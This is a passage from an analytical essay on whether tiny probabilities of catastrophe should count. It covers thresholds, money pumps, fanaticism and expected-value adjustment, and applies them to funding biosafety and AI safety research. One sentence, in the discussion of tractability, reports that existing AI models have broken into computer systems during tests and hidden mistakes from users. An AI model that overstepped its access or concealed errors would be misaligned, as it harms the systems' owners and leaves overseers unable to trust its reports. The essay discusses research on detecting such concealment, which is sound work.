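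Ignored risks can also add up across decisions. If companies release 10,000 products, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a worldwide famine, the chance of at least one famine is about 9.5%. A regulator who judged each product separately and ignored risks that small would approve them all. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that people who want to ignore tiny probabilities should instead set a policy for the combined risk, as a driver does by deciding to wear a seat belt on every trip. That helps, but someone still has to decide which risks to count together.

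Discounting small probabilities can even lead a person to pay for a decision and then pay again to reverse it. Suppose a minister with the same threshold of 4 in 100,000 considers a contract. If the microbe spreads beyond the treated fields, his country will pay $10 billion for a stockpile that would prevent the famine. He counts the payment, which has a 10% chance, but ignores the famine, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance. He therefore refuses the contract and would even pay a small fee for a law that forbids signing it later. But if the microbe does spread, the chance of famine rises to 1 in 10,000, which is above his threshold, so he will pay another fee to repeal the law. Whether or not the microbe spreads, he would have done better to leave the law alone. Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a money pump. Kosonen considers one of this general kind a difficult challenge for anyone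 who wants to discount small probabilities.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a more careful version called tail discounting. It ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores the extremes at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, rather than ignoring single outcomes. This gives the right answer in Pruss's game. It also combines the three routes to famine, because they are about equally bad. But a small difference in probability near the threshold can outweigh an enormous difference in harm. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth counts for less than a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of killing one person. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting either brings back the verdicts it was meant to avoid or leads to circular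 preferences.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas use a story about a person on their deathbed to show that a cleverer rule would not fix the problem with thresholds.

God gives the person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil then offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 99.9%. That looks like an excellent trade, so the person accepts. The devil keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so after n trades the ticket is good for 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ.

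| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 6,904 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁴ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 11,507 | 10¹¹⁵⁰⁷ | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades, the person has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for a ticket that is almost certain to fail, and dies that night. Each trade seemed to be an improvement, but the final ticket seems far worse than the first.

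A person offered this series of trades has only three options. They can refuse at least one trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call *timidity*. They can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call *recklessness* and many philosophers call fanaticism. Or they can deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each ticket may be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. In a summary of the paper, Francis gives everyday examples of the first two. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

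Refusing a trade means turning down ten times the prize to avoid a 0.1% drop in its probability. A person who ignores any probability below 1 in 100,000 must refuse trade 11,508. By then the person has already swapped a certain year for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a longer life, which is the kind of reckless outcome the threshold was supposed to prevent. A higher threshold would stop the trades earlier but also rule out more reasonable precautions.

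Many people's first thought is that larger prizes eventually add little value, because nobody could value 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years of life much more than 10⁹⁹⁹. If value has a ceiling, a trade that offers more years to someone near it is not worth even a small risk. A ceiling is plausible for one person's extra years but less so for other people's lives, because the ten-billionth death in a disaster is presumably as bad as the first for the person who dies.

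Denying that "better than" is transitive leads to another money pump. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, but prefers the first ticket to the last, will pay a small fee for each of the 50,000 trades, then pay once more to get the first ticket back.

### The case for following expected value

The strongest arguments for accepting tiny probabilities show what timid people have to reject. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to redesign the machine so that, when triggered, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 otherwise. This is clearly an improvement. A second redesign saves 100,000 lives in the same 99% of cases and 998 in the rest, which is better still. After 1,000 such redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person, who thinks that no number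 of lives saved at 9.9% could beat 1,000 lives at 10%, must say that at least one redesign was not an improvement, even though each one saved ten times as many people in 99% of cases and only one fewer in the rest.

Another argument concerns events that nobody can affect. If value has an upper limit, the worth of an action depends on how close the world already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could not become trivial just because many wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. They show that timid views in general face a version of this problem, unless goods somehow count for less when they are far away. Hayden Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism at length, uses a related argument about ancient India. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines both arguments and also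 applies the term to disasters. The fanatic holds that for every bad outcome, there is some worse disaster such that even a tiny chance of it would be worse than the bad outcome.

Timid people sometimes favor long shots too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that the past was also excellent. One policy would give everyone alive a modest benefit. Another would help only a few people, and only if the past was in fact dreadful, as an unlikely conspiracy theory claims. If the historians are right, the world's total value is already near its upper limit and the benefit to everyone adds almost nothing, so timid people may prefer the second policy.

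But recklessness has problems too. Suppose a game offers a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4 units, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever prize you won, you would prefer to give it back and play again. The game is therefore better than every possible result of playing it, which is very hard to make sense of. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view allows games like this, unless it gives up an even more basic principle of choice. They also argue that reckless people become obsessed with infinite rewards. A civilisation that was almost certain no infinite reward existed could use nearly all its resources to look for one, and never build the excellent but finite society it could have had.

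Beckstead and Thomas call all three ways out unpalatable and do not recommend any of them. For most real disasters, though, the dilemma is less pressing than the story suggests. If the devil could offer only the lives of people now alive, he would run out after nine trades, and the ticket would still be more than 99% likely to work. Using Kent's count of future lives, he would run out after 17. A regulator who counts only living people and follows expected value will accept one certain death to avoid a risk of catastrophe only if the catastrophe's probability is above about 1 in 8 billion. Some people may still find that too demanding, but it is far less extreme than giving a wallet to a man who says he is from the Seventh Dimension.

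### Shrinking a poorly supported estimate

Pascal could also have questioned his estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion. His only evidence for it was a short conversation, but he multiplied the number as if he had measured it. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend later advises him to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a way to do this in his 2011 essay *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He was thinking of charities that claim to do an enormous amount of good on the basis of rough calculations. His advice is to start with a prior, meaning what you would expect of a typical charity before hearing the claim, and then move towards the claim only as far as the evidence justifies. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

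(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where m is the average for typical charities, s is how much they vary, x is the claimed figure and e is its typical error. A large error makes the claim count for little.

Suppose a research grant of a certain size typically saves one life, with a typical variation of one.

| Claimed lives saved | Typical error of the claim | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
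| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

A claim of ten lives counts for five times as much with good evidence as with poor evidence. When the error grows with the claim, as it does when someone multiplies guesses together, a claim of 1,000 lives raises the estimate less than a claim of ten, so a mugger would gain nothing by promising more.

This result depends on using a bell curve as the prior. With these figures, the curve gives a grant that actually saves 1,000 lives a probability far below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is almost the same as assuming that no such grant exists. If a few grants do vastly more good than the rest, as seems likely, the prior should allow for them and the claimed figure should be reduced less. Karnofsky's method therefore doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who was asking how quickly probabilities should fall as the stakes rise, but it is good advice for anyone who treats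 a rough guess like a measurement.

The allowance for a flawed argument follows the same logic. It gives 90% of the weight to the biologists' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and 10% to the 1% that seemed reasonable without their report. This raises the estimated danger, because the poorly supported number is very low. Applying the method consistently therefore means raising poorly supported low estimates as well as shrinking alarming ones.

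The 1% is a guess too, and deserves the same treatment. Suppose a reader gives it only a 10% chance of being about right, and otherwise thinks that 1 in 10,000 would be closer, since most fears about new farm products have come to nothing. The chance of famine if the argument fails is then about 0.11% on average, and the residual risk is about 1 in 8,500 instead of 1 in 1,000. That is a large reduction, but still about twelve times the biologists' figure. (The calculations below keep the 1% and the 1 in 1,000.)

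Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this sometimes justifies rounding them down to zero. Rounding down is reasonable when there are independent grounds for thinking the probability is tiny. No field trial could distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from 10⁻¹⁸, and the difference matters little if there is a limit to the possible loss. But when nobody knows whether a risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, the lack of evidence doesn't justify treating it as zero, because the higher figure accounts for nearly all of the average probability.

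### Probabilities that people already act on

Advocates of a threshold disagree about where to put it. Pruss says only that it is surely below 1 in 100. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man does not worry about it. Beckstead and Thomas use 1 in 100,000, purely as an illustration. One way to test such figures is to compare them with risks that people already take seriously. The table converts those risks to a 20-year period, to match the microbe case.

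| Risk | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Famine from the microbe, residual risk | 1 in 1,000 |
| Serious harm to one person at the radiation board's cut-off | 1 in 50,000 |
| Famine from the microbe, stated estimate | 1 in 100,000 |
| A large asteroid hits the Earth | 1 in 50 million |
| Kent's limit for killing everyone (10⁻¹⁵ per year) | 1 in 50 trillion |

People act on risks well below the residual risk of 1 in 1,000. NASA's satellite team treats a collision probability of less than half that as high risk, even though a collision would usually destroy only equipment. A threshold of 1 in 100 would exclude both risks, so it is far too high for this purpose.

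The biologists' 1 in 100,000 is also within the range, although Buffon would have ignored it. It is slightly below the radiation board's cut-off, but the board was limiting the danger to a few people, and this is a danger to a billion. Governments pay to study asteroids at a probability 500 times lower. That is better evidence than seat belts, because governments spend money on the asteroid programme, while a belt takes almost no effort to put on. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. For someone who drives 500,000 miles in a lifetime, that is about 1 in 100,000 for a 500-mile trip. Drivers still wear a belt on such a trip, but the essay argues that they may be responding to the 1 in 100 total.

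People have no comparable habit of acting on a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and expected value gives them little reason to if only living people count. A yearly chance of 10⁻¹⁵ of killing all eight billion comes to 0.000008 expected deaths a year, worth about $114 at the official price. A person can therefore ignore such probabilities and still have no excuse for ignoring 1 in 100,000, let alone 1 in 1,000. In a paper described in *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Kosonen makes a similar reply to people who think the risks of a catastrophe for humanity are too low to count. She accepts, for the sake of argument, that one should discount small probabilities, but denies that this is enough to dismiss the risks.

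### When one person changes the risk only slightly

The question is harder when the danger is large but each person's influence on it is tiny. Suppose the total risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone is 1%, and one donor's gift to safety research would lower that probability by one in a billion. With eight billion lives at stake, the gift would save eight lives on average, but it would almost certainly make no difference. If the donor ignores probabilities below some threshold, she has to decide whether to compare that threshold with the 1% or with the one in a billion.

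Suppose a donor's gift would reduce a 1% risk of catastrophe by one in a billion. There is a good argument that the one in a billion is the probability to consider when asking whether it is too small to count. A decision should depend on what it changes, and it would make no sense to spend a fortune on a gift that changed nothing, however great the danger. Here the probability of catastrophe will be almost exactly 1% whether she gives or not. Expected value calculations also use the reduction in risk.

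But suppose a million people are each considering the same gift, and the effects add up. Together they would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9%, saving eight million lives on average. If each of them ignores a one in a billion chance, nobody gives. A single rich donor who could make all million gifts would see a reduction of 1 in 1,000 and count it. The money and the research are the same in both cases, so it is strange that the threshold rules out the gifts in only one of them. Kosonen discusses such cases as "each-we dilemmas", in which a group does worse by a rule when each member follows it. One remedy she considers is for people to ask what they could achieve together.

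Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better result would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people. The vote is then worth $10,000 to the country on average, although it almost certainly won't decide the election. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* holds that the case for causes with a small chance of success is not fundamentally different from the case for voting.

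Gifts can work in the same all-or-nothing way. If a laboratory hires one more researcher for every 1,000 gifts, and each researcher lowers the risk by one in a million, then one gift in 1,000 lowers the risk by that amount and the rest change nothing. A donor who doesn't know whether her gift will lead to a hire lowers the risk by an average of one in a billion.

The comparison with voting has limits. Many people vote out of duty or to express a view, so their voting is weak evidence that they act on tiny probabilities. People also know how votes add up, and close results in small districts show that a few votes can matter. Research into a catastrophe that has never happened has no similar record.

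A critic of the collective argument can add that a donor controls only her own gift. If the other 999,999 people will not contribute, she cannot count their share of the benefit. This objection is serious where the work is useless below some minimum, as with a laboratory that cannot open until it is fully funded. Where the effects add up, her one-in-a-billion chance doesn't depend on the others, and the collective argument only shows why she shouldn't round it down to zero.

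It is also unclear who belongs to the group, and if the group is large enough, almost any influence, even Pascal's, might seem to count. But if a million Pascals each handed a wallet to a mugger, and every promise depended on whether the Seventh Dimension exists, the chance that any of them would receive a reward would still be about 1 in 10 quadrillion. The donors' gifts add up because each pays for more research, while the Pascals' payments are all bets on the same incredible claim.

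Some donors might still prefer to give to a hospital, where they can be confident of helping someone themselves. The forum discussion *against difference making risk aversion* covers this kind of caution, and one contributor replies that the alternatives also have serious problems, including Pascal's mugging if value has no upper limit. A donor may reasonably care about her own part in the result, but the people in danger have no reason to care whose gift lowers the risk, and a government spending their money should not care either.

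Anyone who uses a threshold should apply it to the combined effect of everyone who could realistically contribute to a project. A million gifts that together lower a 1% risk to 0.9% would pass easily. It is at least defensible to ignore a project that could never change the risk by more than 10⁻¹⁵, even with every possible supporter. The donor should still check how her one-in-a-billion estimate was made. If somebody guessed that the whole project would lower the risk by 1 in 1,000 and divided by a million, her estimate is as reliable as that guess.

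## Deciding how much safety research to fund

A research programme rarely removes a danger altogether. Its benefit is the risk reduction, meaning the amount by which it lowers the probability of famine. At the residual risk of 1 in 1,000, the microbe kills a million people on average. If the programme lowers that risk to 0.99 in 1,000, it saves 10,000 lives on average, and the other 990,000 expected deaths remain. A funder who hears only the figure of a million may think almost any sum is worth spending.

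### What $100 million buys

Suppose a funder could spend $100 million on looking for a treatment that kills the microbe once it has escaped. The cost of saving one life, on average, is

cost / (risk × share of the risk removed × lives at stake)

| Share of the risk removed | Cost per life if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Cost per life if the risk is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $1 million |
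| 0.01% | $1 million | $100 million |

Three of these costs are below the official value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, and the fourth is seven times higher. If the risk is a hundred times lower, each life costs a hundred times more to save, and the same is true if the research removes a hundredth as much of the risk. So tractability, which is how much progress the money would make, matters as much as probability. The biologists' report is no help with tractability, because they studied only how likely the famine is. (A donor who pays for a small part of the programme can use the same table, since her share of the cost and her share of the benefit shrink together.)

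A funder can estimate the share of famines that research would prevent by splitting the estimate into steps. For example, the researchers might have a 20% chance of finding a treatment, governments might have a 50% chance of stockpiling it if it exists, and a stockpile might prevent 10% of famines. Multiplying these gives 1%. More optimistic estimates of 60%, 80% and 50% give 24%. The people who know most about these steps are often those who would receive the money, so somebody else should check their numbers.

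### Paying for an answer

Research can also help a regulator decide whether to allow the microbe at all. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone answers a question first.

Suppose selling the microbe is worth $1 trillion, including the value of the lives that better harvests would save, and a life is valued at $13 million, a little below the official figure. At the residual risk, the expected loss from selling it is about $13 trillion, so a regulator with no further information should forbid sales, which avoids the danger but also gives up the benefit.

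Now suppose a study could settle whether the biologists' argument is sound. There is a 90% chance that it is, in which case the risk is 1 in 100,000 and the expected loss is only $0.13 trillion. The regulator can then allow sales. In the other 10% of cases the regulator forbids them, as before. The study is therefore worth

0.9 × ($1 trillion − $0.13 trillion) ≈ $0.78 trillion

(At $14.2 million per life, the study would be worth $0.77 trillion.) If the regulator would otherwise have allowed sales, the study would be worth far more, about $12.9 trillion, because it would prevent sales that do great harm on average.

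A study is worth nothing if no result would change what anyone does. If the microbe's benefits came to only $0.1 trillion, the regulator would forbid it even after learning that the argument was sound. An imperfect study can be worthless for the same reason. If a review that catches 80% of serious flaws finds nothing wrong, the remaining risk is about 1 in 4,400. The expected loss is still about $3 trillion, so the regulator would keep the ban. A single review would have to catch about 94% of serious flaws to change the decision. Two reviews that each catch 80% and miss flaws independently would together catch 96% and be worth about $0.27 trillion, although either one alone would be worth nothing.

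### What governments should pay to protect people alive today

Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of arithmetic to real dangers from the US government's point of view. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

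They propose a set of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

- with a world population of under nine billion, a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points;
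- among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average;
- at $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion;
- if the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and a benefit counts for 7% less with each year of delay, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefits of the precautions therefore exceed their cost even if the government gives no weight to foreigners or future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that, a more common value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

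The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to picture a very large number of worlds like ours, and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement they did not derive from evidence about any particular precaution. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail their most cautious test.

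A package can also be worth its total cost while containing parts that are not worth funding. Suppose the most effective half of the spending brought 80% of the benefit. The first $200 billion would then buy $517 billion worth of safety, but the second would buy only $129 billion worth, so a government should fund the first half and drop the second.

### Jones on AI

Jones asks the narrower question of how much of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In the main case of his March 2025 draft, he assumes a single 1% risk, ten years from now. Unlimited spending could cut that risk to 0.5%, and spending a whole year's GDP would cut it to 0.75%. He also values a life at $10 million today and gives no weight to future generations.

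Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. He also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from a range around his main case. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and the spending achieved little.

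These results seem too high for Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, using his figure of $85,000 for annual GDP per person. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones calculates that a person should pay $100,000 to eliminate the whole 1% risk. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model counts ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption people give up to pay for it.

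A simpler test avoids the problem. Spending 1% of a single year's GDP on safety research, which is $850 per person or about $290 billion for the United States, is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.85% of a 1% risk. Jones's main case implies that it would remove only about 0.35%, so the spending fails the test. But nobody has measured how well such spending works, and a person could reasonably believe that $290 billion would remove far more than 1% of the danger. Jones's conclusion may therefore be right, but it depends on his assumption about how much risk the research would remove.

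In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari questions the other main input, Jones's 1% estimate of the risk. Jones supports it with a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%. Lashkari warns that people tend to overestimate small probabilities and that the wording of a question changes the answers. He also quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the survey's questions assumed the danger was real. For comparison, Lashkari notes that the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, where the trends are easier to predict and the disasters more concrete.

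### What governments have paid to stop asteroids

Both calculations concern what governments should spend, while *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) looks at what they have spent on asteroid impacts, another danger that could kill everyone. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided hardly any money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft called DART deliberately hit a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

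Chevalier puts the chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States or a large part of it at 2.4 in a million per year. This is much higher than the one in a billion usually given for the largest asteroids, because it includes smaller ones. She guesses that NASA's work has halved the danger. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, which saves about 4,100 American lives on average, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Each life saved cost about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones.

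She concludes that the country spends far less on this danger than its usual valuation of life would justify. The calculation is rough, and it treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill every American. Leaving those asteroids out raises the cost to about $1.2 million per life, which is still low. But paying a low price doesn't prove that the government would have refused to pay more. The government has underspent only if NASA could have bought more safety at a similar price and did not.

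In a 2023 survey only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do this work, so public indifference does not explain the small budget. Chevalier suggests that people find it hard to judge how much to spend on improbable events, and that each country would like others to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend very little. Both problems are worse for AI. People can calculate an asteroid's path and test whether a spacecraft moved it, but there is no comparable test for whether a research programme has made a future AI system safer. A country that holds back its own AI industry might even prompt others to take more risks.

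### What AI safety research receives now

Charitable funders publish some figures on funding for AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* collects figures for several other funders, and *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* analyses the grants of one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

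| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Longview | over $60 million | no firm figure |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $34 million | $20–40 million planned |
| Macroscopic Ventures | no firm figure | $100 million planned |

In 2017, according to an estimate quoted in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the whole field spent about $9 million.

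The figures in the table do not add up to the field's budget. The largest gap is that none of them includes what AI companies and governments spend themselves. Coefficient Giving reports commitments, which recipients may spend over several years. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, found only $324.3 million for 2025 in the public database of the fund that covers this work, 8% less than the announced figure. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a figure of more than $1 billion for 2025, but that covers every cause the funder supports. Some of the bulletin's 2026 totals are estimates, made by doubling what a funder had given by June, and the bulletin has no figure for private grants. The analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on one person's reading of 89 organisations' websites.

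Charitable funding for safety research came to several hundred million dollars in 2025 and is growing very fast. One billion dollars is only about 0.003% of US GDP. However, Shulman and Thornley allowed at most $10 billion over a decade for AI safety and governance, and one funder now expects to commit about $1 billion a year.

### Is a 1% chance enough?

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) makes a deliberately minimal case for this research. He argues that people will probably someday develop artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that a reasonable person should assign at least a 1% chance to this happening within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. In his view, even a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade is a credible near-term risk, and people should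 not neglect risks of this kind when they involve extinction or permanent loss of control. He concludes that the danger calls for urgent research and precautions, but does not specify which ones.

The 1% in this argument is the chance that the technology arrives, and the chance of catastrophe is lower. If superintelligence, once built, had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, the overall risk would be 1 in 1,000. With eight billion lives at stake, that is still eight million expected deaths. The argument therefore refutes the view that the subject is not worth discussing, which Chappell says is his target. It doesn't show how much to spend, because it includes no estimate of what the research would achieve.

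Vasco Grilo, one of two critics who replied in the discussion below Chappell's essay, guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 1 in 10 million. He agrees that some research is worthwhile, but denies that more of it is urgent. At his figure, a $1 billion programme would have to remove about 9% of the risk to justify its cost at the official value of a life, while a $10 million study would have to remove only 0.09%. Somebody who accepts Grilo's estimate should therefore fund small studies and scrutinise large programmes.

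The other critic, an AI researcher who writes as fergusq, puts the chance of superintelligence within a decade far below 1% and argues that even at 1% the research would be a poor use of money. In fergusq's view, the problem is not neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already work on it, and it is not tractable, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell defends his probability by saying that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of rapid progress than in an average one, but says he doesn't know enough about safety research to judge the other objections.

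The point about neglect is stronger now than when fergusq made it in January. Early money usually pays for the most promising projects. If, for example, each doubling of annual spending removed the same amount of risk, an extra dollar would now achieve less than 1% of what it did in 2017, because spending has grown more than a hundredfold since then. That is a good reason not to judge new grants by the success of old ones, but the extra dollar may still be worth spending if the danger is large enough.

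The claim about tractability is weaker. Existing AI models have broken into computer systems during tests and hidden mistakes from users, so researchers can study concealment and how to detect it without waiting for superintelligence. What they learn may not apply to much more capable systems, so a funder should discount the benefit. But fergusq's argument would also have ruled out research on rocket safety before anyone had reached orbit, when engineers could already learn a good deal from smaller rockets.

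### Better uses for the money

*AI Safety Remains Underfunded by More Than 3 OOMs* (3 OOMs is a factor of a thousand) raises an objection to Jones's figure of $10 million per life. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, 2,000 times less.

This is a serious objection, because the official value of a life is the most a government should pay, and a funder should look for the lowest price. Even if the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the microbe programme in the table costs $10,000 per life saved, twice what the charities need. It would have to remove 2% of the risk to match them. Giving $1 billion to such charities would save about 200,000 lives. To do as much good, the same amount spent on AI safety research would have to lower the probability of killing everyone by 1 in 40,000. If the risk is 1%, that means removing 0.25%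 of it. Some safety programmes may manage that, but their supporters have to argue that they would.

One partial answer is that charities could not keep saving lives at $5,000 each if they received hundreds of billions of dollars, because they would run out of the cheapest opportunities. Another is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, which matters a great deal to some people and not at all to others. A third applies only to governments, because a health ministry that already pays millions of dollars per life saved for road safety cannot reject safety research by pointing to a charity it does not intend to fund.

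### Research that increases the danger

Research into what keeps the microbe alive in the wild could help biologists kill it, but it could also help a rival company make a hardier one. Suppose the $100 million programme removes 1% of the risk through the treatment and adds 0.4% by helping rivals. The net reduction is 0.6%, so the cost per life rises from $10,000 to about $16,700. If the programme added more than 1%, it would increase the overall risk, whatever it cost.

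AI research has the same difficulty. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, so companies may deploy them sooner and more widely. Lashkari doubts that anyone can neatly separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. But faster development is not necessarily worse. Jones cites work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggesting that if humanity is passing through a dangerous period, getting through it quickly may be best.

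A funder can address this objection by estimating each project's side effects separately. Research on detecting hidden aims probably does less to speed up AI than research on making systems more capable assistants, although nobody has measured either effect. Some findings can be shared first with the people who need them for defence. The objection is a good reason to reject particular projects, but it would justify rejecting all safety research only if the harm were usually larger than the benefit.

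### Numbers too unreliable to use

In their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can estimate a probability from how often similar events have happened, or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. For human extinction caused by AI, there is no suitable record and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can check whether forecasters are any good at judging events of this kind. They prefer policies that would be helpful even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

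In the discussion of Chappell's essay, Yarrow Bouchard points out that if a decade passes without superintelligence, a person who gave it a 2% chance and a person who gave it a 0.002% chance can both say they were right. The first person gave an uneventful decade a 98% chance and the second gave it a 99.998% chance, so by Bayes' rule it shifts the odds between their views by only 2%.

Estimates of the probability of famine are unreliable, but a funder can often decide without a precise one. If the $100 million programme would remove 1% of the risk, it is worth its cost at the official value of $13 million per life whenever the probability of famine is above about 1 in 1.4 million. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 and someone who thinks it is 1 in 100,000 should therefore both fund it. Shulman and Thornley defend their own estimates in the same way, since these often need only exceed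 some low value. But banning the microbe would forgo sales worth $1 trillion, which is justified only if the probability is above about 1 in 13,000, so the first person should support the ban and the second should oppose it.

The objection is therefore much stronger against costly restrictions than against research. Governments also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to use a number. A ministry that declines to fund the programme is acting as if the risk, or the share of it that the programme would remove, were very low, and it should be able to explain why it believes that.

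Some economists think that when people cannot settle on one probability, they should consider every plausible one and prepare for the worst. On this view, which Lashkari mentions, unreliable estimates call for more precaution, the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion. But this approach gives great power to whoever can get the most alarming figure accepted as plausible, so it is safer to average over the plausible figures and check whether the decision would change across the range.

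### Dividing a budget

Suppose the funder has another $100 million and two proposals. The first would block only the biologists' original scenario. The second would build emergency food stores, which would help in a famine from any cause. This comparison uses the stated estimates of 1 in 100,000 for the original scenario and 5 in 100,000 for all routes together.

| | Work on the original scenario | Emergency food stores |
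|---|---|---|
| Risk it can affect | 0.5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Share of that risk removed | 20% | 4% |
| Lives saved on average | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost per life | $100,000 | $50,000 |

The first proposal can affect a risk of only 0.5 in 100,000, because in half of the cases the original scenario covers, the altered soil bacteria would cause a famine anyway. The food stores remove a much smaller share of a much larger risk, and save twice as many lives. Narrow work would be the better choice if it removed more than 40% of the risk it can affect, or if most of the danger came from that one scenario. A funder who allows for mistakes in the biologists' argument has to make a similar allowance for the other routes before comparing them. Otherwise, the route that someone has studied will look the most dangerous.

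Broad work has a further advantage when it helps against smaller disasters, as the food stores would by saving lives in an ordinary drought. Shulman and Thornley argue that their precautions against pandemics would be worth the cost even if they prevented only pandemics like Covid-19. Such pandemics have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the precautions would cost. This argument also meets Narayanan and Kapoor's objection because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

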